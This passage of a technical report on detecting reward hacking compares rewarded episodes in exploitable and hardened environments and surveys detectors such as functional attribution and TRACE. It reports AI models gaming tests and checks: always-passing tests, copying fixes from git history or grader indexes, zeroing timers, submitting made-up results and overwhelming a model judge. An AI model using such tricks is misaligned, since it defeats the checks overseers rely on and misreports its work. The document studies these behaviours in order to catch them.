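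Hardening can also block honest work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues found that when they used only a reference solution to check patches, the fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the real exploits. When Zeng and colleagues removed their checks on patches, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. If a secure environment rejects an honest method, the reference set will lack that method, and the detector may flag it as abnormal in other environments. Hardening can also make a task more difficult, which complicates comparison with the original.

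### What hardening leaves behind

Hardening can greatly reduce the exploits that researchers know how to detect. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as metadata files that contained the answers. Four defences together cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single defence, which moved grading outside the agent's sandbox and protected the relevant files, cut the exploit rate to 3.8%.

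The remaining 0.8% counts only exploits that Thaman's fixed rules could recognise, and he describes the measured rates as lower bounds. He found no missed exploits in a manual audit of 50 unflagged runs, but by the formula above, that result is consistent with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. The experiment is good evidence that simple defences work against known exploits, but much weaker evidence that almost no exploits remained.

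Even a perfect test of the code cannot catch some shortcuts. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of agent task at once, including CodeWorld, where the agent adds features to existing software. They found that models retrieved finished solutions that the builders had left in the environment. On a separate set of bug-fixing tasks, a model used `git show` to look up the official fix in the project's history. In CodeWorld, models copied the missing code from build files, installed packages and caches. In one early run, they did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of those that earned reward.

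The researchers removed the leaked history, build files and duplicate code, and protected the test files from tampering. A more careful verifier would not have replaced these changes, because the copied code was correct. Both verifiers in a djinn-style pair would have accepted it, so the reward gap would have been zero. A secure environment therefore has to control what the policy can reach as well as how the verifier scores its output. The fix covers only the leaks the researchers identified, which models had already started using by the time they were found.

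In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected exploitable environments by running more than 40,000 attacks on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. They confirmed 331 tasks as exploitable, with 3,632 recorded hacks. The most common type, which appeared in 2,243 hacks, was code that passed the tests without implementing any real logic. Most of the exploits targeted individual tasks rather than shared testing software, which makes them harder to patch in bulk.

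A single task can also have several unrelated flaws. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by building empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Blocking one of these exploits would not have blocked the others.

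Even the number of exploitable tasks is uncertain. Zhong, Segal and colleagues count 323 exploitable environments and Zeng and colleagues count 409, although both also report audits with 3,632 hacks. For Terminal Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the three papers report 14, 13 and 47 exploitable tasks. An engineer who assumed every unlisted task was secure would get a very different reference set depending on which count they used.

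### Planting exploits on purpose

Builders can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment with a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hacks that the designer specifies. Each hack $h$ is a function of the agent's observations and next action that returns 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise. A program can therefore record each use of a planted hack with certainty, without a person or a language model judging it.

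The researchers applied this to text-based games by adding a simulated file system. In single-player games, the file system might contain a hidden file with the solution, or source code with a bug that the agent could use to win. Reading the hidden file, for example, triggers a hack.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. It added a folder called `admin/` containing each task's solution and tests, and monitored whether the agent opened those files. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs with the ordinary prompt, and in 15.9% when the prompt warned it to avoid unintended solutions. These figures measure access to the files, and an agent that opened them might still have done some or all of the task itself.

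Removing the folder would give each task a counterpart that is secure against the planted exploits but keeps any flaws in the original task. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni call their measurements "sound but not complete" because every recorded hack is real, but an agent that cheats in some other way is counted as honest. They used a revised edition of Terminal Bench with fewer known flaws. Zeng and colleagues counted 47 exploitable tasks in the previous edition, which suggests how many there may have been to fix.

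A policy's behaviour with planted exploits is also weak evidence of what it would do with others, so a policy that ignores every listed exploit could still use an unlisted one. Of four models that Roth, Bercovich and Efroni compared, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions. In the text games, GPT-5.4-mini never read the hidden solution but triggered the planted bug in 40% of trajectories.

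### Does security presuppose the answer?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that nobody can specify a reward that captures what people want in every situation, because doing so would take more information than people could realistically communicate. Every verifier is therefore a crude substitute for such a reward.

Applied to the cross-environment check, this leads to an objection of circularity:

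1. To certify an environment as secure, a builder must know that every output it rewards does the task.
2. To know that, the builder needs an account of what the task is really for, which amounts to having the intended reward $R^*$.
3. A builder who had $R^*$ could use it to train the policy or judge its outputs directly, and would not need to compare mechanisms.

If all three premises hold, the check is either impossible to set up or unnecessary. But the first premise is true only if "secure" means free of exploits. To secure an environment against a list of specific cheats, a builder only has to recognise those cheats and confirm that they no longer work. For example, a builder doesn't need to define every acceptable way to sort a list to see that emptying it is not sorting it.

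The third premise also does not account for the number of outputs that need judging. A person might be able to judge a few hundred carefully, but not the millions that a training run produces. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) similarly used various cheaper verifiers for training on maths problems and GPT-4o to judge answers to 1,000 sampled problems at each checkpoint. With one small verifier model, the training reward and GPT-4o's judgement diverged sharply after about 450 training steps. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, but the example shows that a better judge can be useful even when it is too expensive to provide the training reward.

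The second premise still partly holds, because people can disagree about what belongs on the list. In one case from Zeng and colleagues' audit, an agent had to repair a script for cloning a disk image. It replaced the copying step with a hard link, which gives the same file a second name. The verifier confirmed that both names existed and had identical contents. A builder can call this an exploit only if they know that a clone should be an independent copy, for instance so that it survives damage to the original. Terminal Wrench puts 849 of its hacks in a category for solutions that satisfy the wording of the task but violate its intent. People could also disagree about copying a fix from a project's history, which is a shortcut if the task is meant to test programming skill but could be sensible if the owner only wants the bug fixed.

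Builders therefore need some understanding of what a task is for, but they can apply it to one case at a time. However, unlisted exploits enter the reference set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 rewarded episodes from secure environments, and 30 of them used an unlisted exploit. That is 3%, so ARC's rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ treats the exploit as normal, and raising $\varepsilon$ far enough to flag it would also flag any honest method that is equally rare. Comparing environments would not help either if the same exploit also earned reward in the exploitable ones, because there would be no mismatch.

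### Tasks with a complete check and open-ended tasks

Whether a verifier can rule out every wrong answer by checking outputs depends on the task. For a single list of numbers, a builder can define a correct sort exactly: each number is at least as large as the one before it, and every number appears as often as in the original list. No wrong answer meets both conditions. A function that has to sort any list is harder to check, because a verifier can only try some lists, and a table of stored answers could pass. Ruling out such a table requires a proof about the code.

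*Countdown-Code* uses a maths task whose answers researchers can check completely. The model can tamper with the test program to obtain reward without solving the problem, but researchers can identify every such case because they can compute the true reward separately. For tasks of this kind, a builder can nearly eliminate exploits by moving the check out of the model's reach, although the surrounding software may still have flaws.

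KernelBench is less clear-cut, because a program has to be fast as well as correct. Success is precisely defined, but a model can still tamper with the speed measurement. An early verifier used an ordinary Python timer, which the model could alter so that it always returned zero. One attacker that could read the verifier instead slowed down the program used for comparison, producing a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers that could not read the verifier never found this trick in 49 attempts on the same task. After Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 could not exploit any of them without hints, but it still exploited 88.7% of them when it could read the verifier.

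For open-ended work, such as assisting a user or writing a report, no complete check exists, and the verifier is often another language model. During training experiments with *Gaia2*, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the model judging them and made it approve wrong results. After the agent had found this flaw, the developers fixed it by adding a check on style.

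In open-ended tasks, builders can therefore claim security only against listed exploits, and they need another way to estimate how many unlisted ones remain. They could have people review a random sample of rewarded outputs from the secure environments. By the formula above, if reviewers found no cheats in 299 outputs, builders could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the rewarded outputs are cheats. If reviewers catch only half of the cheats they see, they would need to review about 600 outputs. A larger sample doesn't help with types of cheat that reviewers cannot recognise.

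## How the comparison works

Once engineers have a set of secure environments, they can check which of the policy's mechanisms still earn reward there. Nobody appears to have published a formal version of this comparison, so the notation, formulas and worked example below are this report's own derivation, which draws on ARC's $\varepsilon$ rule and an older statistical theory of contaminated samples.

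### From paired tasks to a flag

The procedure has six steps:

1. Pair each task with a secure version, changing only what is needed to block the known exploits.
2. Run the same policy on both versions, with no training in between.
3. Keep the episodes that earned reward and set the others aside.
4. Group the rewarded episodes by mechanism, using the same groups for both versions.
5. Work out each mechanism's share of the rewarded episodes in each set.
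6. Flag any mechanism that is common in the exploitable set and nearly absent from the secure one.

Let $N_E$ be the number of rewarded episodes in the exploitable set and $n_E(m)$ the number that mechanism $m$ produced. $N_S$ and $n_S(m)$ are the same counts for the secure set. The shares are

$$q_E(m) = \frac{n_E(m)}{N_E}, \qquad q_S(m) = \frac{n_S(m)}{N_S}$$

Engineers have to decide in advance what "common" and "nearly absent" mean. They might flag a mechanism if $q_E(m)$ is at least 5% and $q_S(m)$ is at most 1%.

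The *total variation distance* summarises the whole comparison in one number:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m \left| q_E(m) - q_S(m) \right|$$

The distance is 0 when every mechanism has the same share in both sets and 1 when the sets have no mechanism in common. It doesn't show which mechanism caused the difference or whether that mechanism's share rose or fell, so the flag in step 6 has to be based on the individual shares.

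Pairing matters because difficulty also affects how often a policy cheats. Thaman built harder versions of his tasks with the same exploits. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. For OpenAI's o3, the exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. If engineers compared hard exploitable tasks with unrelated easy secure ones, they could not tell how much of a mismatch came from the patch and how much from the difference in difficulty.

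### Patches the policy cannot see

A patch is the change that makes an environment secure. It is invisible if it changes only the scoring and leaves the prompt, files and tool responses the same. In the sorting task, for example, a stricter verifier could reject the always-equal object after the policy submits its code.

With an invisible patch, the policy receives the same input in both versions, so it behaves the same way apart from randomness in how it picks words. It writes the always-equal object just as often as before. Engineers who compared all the episodes would find no difference between the two sets, even if the policy cheated on every task.

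The difference appears only among the rewarded episodes. Suppose the policy uses mechanism $m$ in a share $P(m)$ of all episodes, and a fraction $r_E(m)$ of those episodes earn reward in the exploitable set. Then

$$q_E(m) = \frac{P(m)\,r_E(m)}{\sum_k P(k)\,r_E(k)}$$

and the same formula with $r_S$ gives $q_S(m)$. An invisible patch leaves $P(m)$ unchanged and reduces the exploit's success rate to zero.

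Engineers can therefore run the policy once and score each output with both verifiers, which also removes the random variation between runs. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested language models this way in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, the closest published case of a comparison with an invisible patch. The models read descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and had to find a rule that distinguished them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weaker verifier checked only whether an answer labelled those particular trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The stronger verifier renamed every train and car before checking the same answer again, so a list of the old names failed while a real rule still passed.

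On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 mini at its high reasoning setting found a real rule on about 110 (44%) and passed the weaker verifier with a shortcut on another 59. Shortcuts therefore made up about 35% of its rewarded answers under the weaker verifier and none under the stronger one, which gives a distance of 0.35. For GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, the same calculation gives about 0.96.

The result under the stronger verifier is zero by definition, because Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut only if it passes the weaker verifier and fails the stronger one. The cross-environment check needs groups that do not depend on the score. If engineers group the buggy sort that drops repeated numbers with other honest attempts at sorting, the group keeps earning reward in the secure set, so the check does not flag it.

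Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in which verifier supplied the reward. In the copy trained on the weaker verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By about step 500 they were roughly 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the other copy, the scores stayed together throughout. This is good evidence that a flawed verifier can cause the mismatch, although it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

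A check that uses an invisible patch can miss an exploit when the same answer also does the task. In the LeetCode benchmark, most of the trained models' correct answers also replaced the tests. If engineers rescored the answers with the real tests, test replacement would still be common among the rewarded answers, so the check would not flag it. To avoid this, engineers have to group episodes by the computation that earned the reward. Under the real tests, the reward always came from the computation that solved the problem.

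A similar difficulty arises when an exploit adds a bonus to an honest reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built a toy environment in which a small model answers simple questions. A correct answer earns 1.0, and on questions about colour, each use of a word such as "actually" earns another 0.1. If a patch removed the bonus, "A banana is actually yellow" would still earn 1.0, so it would count as a rewarded episode in both sets. Engineers would have to split each episode's reward by source and compare the amounts. The unwanted word accounts for 0.1 of the 1.1 points before the patch, or about 9%, and for none afterwards.

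### Patches the policy can see

A patch is visible if it changes anything the policy observes. The policy may then compute something different in the secure version, and a comparison of all episodes can also show a difference.

Ward and colleagues used both invisible and visible patches on *Countdown-Code*, where the model must combine a list of integers into an expression that equals a target. The prompt contains a solution function to complete and a function that tests it, and the model returns both. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule against reusing integers, or substituting an easier problem. To identify legitimate solutions, the researchers also ran a test that the model could not alter, which works as an invisible patch. To measure skill separately, they removed both functions from the prompt, so the model had nothing to tamper with. This patch is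 visible because it changes the prompt.

Removing the test function blocks a whole class of exploits. When Ward and colleagues penalised the model for always-passing tests, it stopped writing them, but it learned to delete the rule against reusing integers in about 26% of episodes. A monitor that looked only for always-passing tests would have missed this. Neither exploit can earn reward without a test function in the task, so the cross-environment check should flag either one if it is common in the original version. This is a prediction, because the researchers did not compare mechanisms.

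Thaman describes a case where a visible patch changed the policy's behavior. The task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers in two calls. After Thaman removed the index, o3 solved the task honestly.

Another of his cases is closer to an invisible patch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up results with an empty model file. The submission passed, but the grader later recomputed the results outside the sandbox and caught the exploit. That later check could not have affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero's behavior, because the episode had already ended.

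A change to the scoring can also become visible partway through an episode. If a coding agent can run the verifier while it works, it may try the always-equal object, see the test fail and write a real sort. Its computation is the same in both versions until the failure appears, and can differ after that. Engineers who want an invisible patch have to withhold the secure verifier's result until the end and leave the rest of the task unchanged. For example, the prompts in EleutherAI's djinn problems include hints about the flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. Scoring the same answer with the secure verifier is an invisible patch, but also deleting the hints would make it visible.

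### A thousand tasks

Suppose the policy in the earlier example attempted 1,000 tasks once each. It earned reward on 800 (520 by the exploit, 200 by method A and 80 by method B) and failed the other 200. The engineers now build a secure version of every task.

Suppose first that the policy has a fixed habit of trying the exploit, whether or not it can work, and that it can't see the patch. If the engineers rescore the same outputs, all 520 exploits fail and only the 280 honest solutions are still rewarded.

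Suppose instead that the policy is conditional, so it exploits where it predicts an exploit will work and does the task elsewhere. If it can detect the patch, it attempts legitimate solutions on the 520 tasks it used to exploit. Say it solves 140 of them, 100 by method A and 40 by method B, and does as well as before on the tasks it didn't exploit before. That leaves 420 rewarded episodes.

| | Exploitable set | Secure set: fixed habit, invisible patch | Secure set: conditional policy, visible patch |
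|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 520 (65%) | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | 200 (25%) | 200 (71.4%) | 300 (71.4%) |
| Method B | 80 (10%) | 80 (28.6%) | 120 (28.6%) |
| Total rewarded | 800 | 280 | 420 |
| Total failed | 200 | 720 | 580 |

The shares in the secure set are the same in both cases, and so is the distance:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.65-0| + |0.25-0.714| + |0.10-0.286|\right) = 0.65$$

The exploit meets the conditions for a flag because its share falls from 65% to zero. Methods A and B do not, because their shares rise. Under the fixed habit, method A's share nearly triples even though it earns no more rewards than before. Shares must add up to 100%, so the honest methods' combined share rises by the amount the exploit's share falls.

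The failed episodes distinguish the two policies where the distance does not. The policy with the fixed habit tried the exploit in 520 of its 720 failures, while the conditional policy never tried it in the secure set.

The nearest published theory comes from Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. They compare a sample that contains only normal cases with a second sample that mixes normal cases with an unknown proportion $\pi$ of novel ones. If the rewarded secure episodes are the normal sample and the rewarded exploitable episodes are the mixture, their model becomes

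$$q_E(m) = (1-\pi)\,q_S(m) + \pi\,q_X(m)$$

where $q_X(m)$ is mechanism $m$'s share of the rewards that came from exploits. Blanchard and colleagues proved that for any permitted rate of false alarms, the best detector ranks cases by how much more common they are in the mixture than in the normal sample. It needs no labelled examples of novelties. In the 1,000-task example, the ratio $q_E(m)/q_S(m)$ is 0.35 for both honest methods and infinite for the exploit.

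$\pi$ is the smallest proportion of novel cases that could explain the difference between the samples. For a list of mechanisms, it equals 1 minus the lowest ratio. Here it is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, which equals the share of rewards that came from the exploit.

This estimate assumes that the policy uses the same mix of honest methods in both sets. An invisible patch preserves the mix as long as the secure verifier still accepts the same honest answers, but a visible patch may change it. If the conditional policy had solved all 140 extra tasks by method B, method B would account for 220 of the 420 rewarded secure episodes, or 52.4%. Its ratio would be 0.19, and the estimate of $\pi$ would rise to 0.81 even though exploits still earned only 65% of the rewards. The total variation distance would remain 0.65, which makes it the safer summary in this case.

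### Recalibrating the ε rule

When the engineers used the 800 episodes as their own reference set, no value of $\varepsilon$ made ARC's rule flag only the exploit. The result is different when the rewarded secure episodes are the reference set. In the fixed-habit case, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a plausibly good set of mechanisms must explain at least 278 of the 280 episodes. Method A explains 200 and method B explains 80, so every plausibly good set must contain both. No set needs the exploit, because it explains none of the episodes.

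On the original 800 episodes, the recalibrated rule flags all 520 exploits and none of the 280 honest solutions. The conditional policy gives the same result, because a plausibly good set then has to explain at least 416 of 420 episodes and must again include both honest methods. In both cases, any $\varepsilon$ below method B's share of 28.6% would work.

The secure set also avoids the main drawback of an early checkpoint. Its reference episodes come from the current policy, so method B counts as normal even if the policy learned it late in training.

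The range of workable values would be narrower in practice, because a real policy probably uses many honest methods, some of them rare. A method that accounts for 0.5% of rewarded secure episodes has about a one in four chance of not appearing in a sample of 280. The rule would then flag it at any value of $\varepsilon$, just as it flags an exploit. Engineers can reduce this risk by collecting more secure episodes.

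The comparison could also use the secure episodes without sorting them into groups. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how well a small trusted set explains the model's behaviour on a new input, and treats a poor explanation as a sign of an abnormal mechanism. Rewarded secure episodes could serve as the trusted set. The paper's main tests involved backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), so they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

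### The mismatch expected by chance

If the policy runs separately on the two versions, the shares will differ somewhat even without an exploit. The engineers need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Researchers can use the secure set to estimate how much the shares vary by chance. They randomly split its tasks into two halves, calculate the distance between the rewarded episodes in one half and those in the other, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. These distances reflect chance variation because no listed exploit works in either half. If the policy made several attempts at each task, all attempts at a task should go in the same half, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

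For the conditional policy, each half would contain about 210 rewarded episodes. The distance between halves would average about 0.035 and exceed 0.09 in about 4% of splits, so the observed distance of 0.65 is far too large to be due to chance. The halves are smaller than the sets in the real comparison and therefore noisier, so the test somewhat overstates the distance expected by chance.

The baseline depends heavily on the number of mechanisms. If 400 rewarded secure episodes were spread evenly over 50 mechanisms, the distance between random halves would average about 0.27. A distance of 0.2 would then be no evidence of a mismatch, though it would be strong evidence if there were only two honest methods.

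The engineers have to test each mechanism separately to identify which one is responsible. Fisher's exact test, which Thaman used to compare exploit rates before and after hardening, gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. But if the engineers test 50 mechanisms and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they should expect two or three false alarms even when nothing is wrong. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the engineers would flag a mechanism only if its test gives a probability of 0.1% or less.

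This correction makes rare exploits harder to detect. With 420 rewarded secure episodes, a mechanism must make up at least about 1.6% of the exploitable set for its complete absence from the secure set to be significant at the 0.1% level. If a less common exploit were absent from the secure set, the engineers couldn't rule out chance.

The engineers could instead reuse the random splits. For each split, they would record the largest fall in any mechanism's share from one half to the other. They would then flag a mechanism only if its real fall exceeds 95% of those values. This method automatically accounts for the number of mechanisms.

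All these tests check only whether two samples differ. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) notes that detecting contamination without examples of it reduces to this two-sample problem. A significant result therefore shows that the policy earns reward differently in the two sets, but the engineers still have to rule out harmless causes.

A small distance is harder to interpret. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method can place a useful upper limit on $\pi$ for every kind of data, because novel cases can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal ones. The exception is data with a finite number of possible values, such as a fixed list of mechanisms, but the limit then covers only differences that show up between the groups. If the engineers had mistakenly put the exploit and method A in one group, that group's share would have fallen from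 90% in the exploitable set to 71.4% in the secure one. The distance would have been only 0.19, and the check would have flagged nothing.

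## Tools for telling whether two outputs share a mechanism

Comparing exploitable and secure environments requires grouping rewarded episodes by mechanism. The tools that researchers have tested so far measure how closely one output resembles others internally, for example in its activations, its sensitivity to small changes in the weights, or the amount of reasoning it needed, but they cannot directly list a model's mechanisms.

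Some of these tools need labelled examples of exploits. Others need only a trusted set, so they could flag an exploit that nobody has listed.

Six studies published between 2023 and 2026 cover the main approaches. None took its reference set from rewarded episodes in patched environments, although one used such episodes as test cases. Claims about how each tool would perform with such a reference set are therefore inferences from the tool's design and results.

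### Tampered measurements

In 2023, the AI safety group Redwood Research built four datasets about measurement tampering, or making measurements look good without achieving the outcome they should track. One of them recreates the diamond in the vault in short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond object in a list, may then remove it, and runs three checks on the list. In a tampered case, the program might remove the diamond and replace Python's `str` function with one that always returns text containing "Diamond", so a check that searches for that word still passes.

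Redwood trained a language model to predict the results of the checks, then tried to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond was really there. They had a trusted set without tampering and an untrusted set on which they trained the detector using only the measurements.

One method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, assumes that when nobody has tampered, a single fact (the diamond is there) explains why all three checks pass. It tries to exploit the computation that trusted cases share with the untampered cases in the untrusted set. It did not work on three of the four datasets.

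A simpler method did best on most of the datasets. If some checks pass and others fail, at least one must have been tampered with. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every check passed. On most datasets, this probe still fell well short of one trained on the true answers.

Paired verifiers could supply similar evidence about reward hacking. An output that passes the exploitable verifier and fails the secure one resembles a case where the checks disagree. Engineers could train a probe to separate such outputs from rewarded secure episodes. The probe might also catch an unlisted exploit that passes both verifiers, if that exploit shares enough computation with the listed ones. As with the reward gap, the training examples could include honest but buggy answers.

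### Outliers among activations

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, kept the division into trusted and untrusted cases but dropped the examples of tampering. They fine-tuned two openly available models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named a character like Bob. In an addition task that Keenan and colleagues describe, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he answers 36 for 12 + 14.

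The trusted set contained only Alice questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used new names for both characters. With only one name for each character, a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except one.

Their basic detector fits a distribution to the trusted activations and measures how far a new case lies from its centre. If $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ records how the numbers vary together, the *Mahalanobis distance* of a new activation $a$ is

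$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2 and the second about 9, because trusted cases rarely combine a high first number with a low second one.

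The researchers report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomaly a higher score than a random normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Averaged over their detectors, four of the tasks came out as follows:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

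No detector worked well on every model and task. Some failures can be explained by Llama never properly learning Bob's behaviour on several datasets, which left little to detect. But Llama did learn the behaviour for populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor there. Running several detectors together might not help much, because those that relied on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis distance had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with two alternatives.

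On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.83) as when they disagreed (0.79), so it did not depend on wrong answers. This is encouraging for a check on mechanisms, but the detector might still have responded to the type of character in the prompt instead of the rule the model used.

Rewarded secure episodes would improve on this reference set in one respect, because both versions of a paired environment pose the same problem and so avoid accidental differences. Johnston and colleagues trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, which sometimes changed more than the difficulty. In a science quiz, the correct label was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones.

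But keeping only the rewarded episodes brings back some of the difference in difficulty. If the patch is invisible, a policy with a fixed habit of cheating earns rewards in the patched environment only on tasks it solves honestly, and these may be easier. Thaman's 13 models all cheated more on harder tasks. A detector could then flag exploits simply because they come from hard tasks. Engineers could reduce this risk by sampling many attempts at each task and using only tasks where the policy sometimes cheats and sometimes succeeds honestly.

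The check also lets engineers examine all the exploitable episodes together. Johnston and colleagues tried a detector that looks for directions in which an unlabelled batch varies more than the trusted set does. It averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance, which scores each case separately. An exploit that earns many rewards should produce this kind of shared variation.

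### Losses that move together

A model can learn to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. Keenan and colleagues therefore leave activations aside. Their method, functional attribution, makes small changes to the model's weights and measures whether two outputs become more or less likely together:

1. Take many small random steps away from the trained weights, staying close to them and in a region where the model still performs well on trusted data.
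2. After each step, record the *loss* of every trusted output and every new output. The loss is a number that rises as the changed model finds the output less likely.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new output's losses and those of each trusted output.
4. Average these correlations. A low average suggests an abnormal mechanism.

If $\ell_x$ is the series of losses for the new output and $\ell_i$ the series for trusted output $i$, the score is

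$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}(\ell_i,\ell_x)$$

In an invented example, four changes to the weights might give these losses:

| Change | Trusted honest sort | New honest sort | Always-equal object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The new honest sort has a correlation of almost 1 with the trusted one, while the always-equal object has a correlation of about 0.26. The two honest sorts respond alike because they depend on the same weights.

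In one set of backdoor tests, the researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to give a fixed hostile reply in response to a hidden trigger, and used 313 normal replies as the trusted set. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, functional attribution reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, functional attribution reached 1.00 and the best of the four reached 0.91.

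These cases are easy in one way, because the hostile reply was always the same short sentence and anyone reading the outputs would notice it. The tests on images are closer to reward hacking, because a classifier might give the same label, "aeroplane", whether a picture shows an aeroplane or contains a hidden pattern. With one kind of hidden pattern, the average correlation separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

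Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky arithmetic model. With only Alice cases in the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all the test cases at once separated Bob from Alice perfectly, although both characters could only answer "True" or "False". The researchers conclude that it captured different mechanisms, but this is weak evidence. They used one name for each character, so a detector could succeed based on the name alone, and simpler detectors also do best on arithmetic.

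Their theory explains why backdoors should be detectable. The covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_x,\ell_z)\approx \nabla\ell_x^{\top}\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z$$

where each gradient $\nabla\ell$ shows which weight changes affect that output, $H$ records how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the size of the random steps. A stealthy backdoor has to use directions that barely affect normal behaviour, since otherwise it would harm ordinary performance and somebody would notice. If normal outputs depend only on sharp directions and the backdoor only on flat ones, the expression is zero. In practice, the separation is only partial.

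Reinforcement learning does not similarly push a policy to keep an exploit separate from its normal behavior. The always-equal object and the honest sort both require the policy to understand the task and write valid Python. Their losses may therefore move together more than those of a backdoor and a normal reply, and the reported figures could overstate how well the method would detect exploits.

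Its tolerance of an imperfect trusted set is more promising, because a secure reference set may contain unlisted exploits. In an image test, the researchers put triggered examples into the trusted set. AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the set contained the trigger they were trying to detect, but only to 0.983 when 5% contained a different trigger. An average correlation falls off gradually, whereas ARC's rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ treats any exploit with a share above 1% as fully normal.

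The trusted set can also be small. In the same image test, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 when the score was the highest average correlation with any one class. The main drawback is computing time, at about 26 seconds per output for an 8-billion-parameter model on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, the 800 exploitable and 280 secure episodes in the earlier fixed-habit example would take nearly eight hours. Larger models or longer outputs would take more time.

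### Rewards from unfinished reasoning

Cheating is often less work than doing the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this to detect hacks that a model's written reasoning conceals. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and measures how much reward the answers earn. If $r(t)$ is the average reward after a fraction $t$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

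$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 r(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of about 0.98. A policy that works out the answer might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for a score of about 0.28.

TRACE needs no labelled exploits. Its threshold is the average score of the policy before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that this policy does not hack. The researchers tested it on maths and coding problems with planted flaws. In one maths version, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. In another, the verifier also accepted any negative number, and some models learned to reason normally and then add a minus sign.

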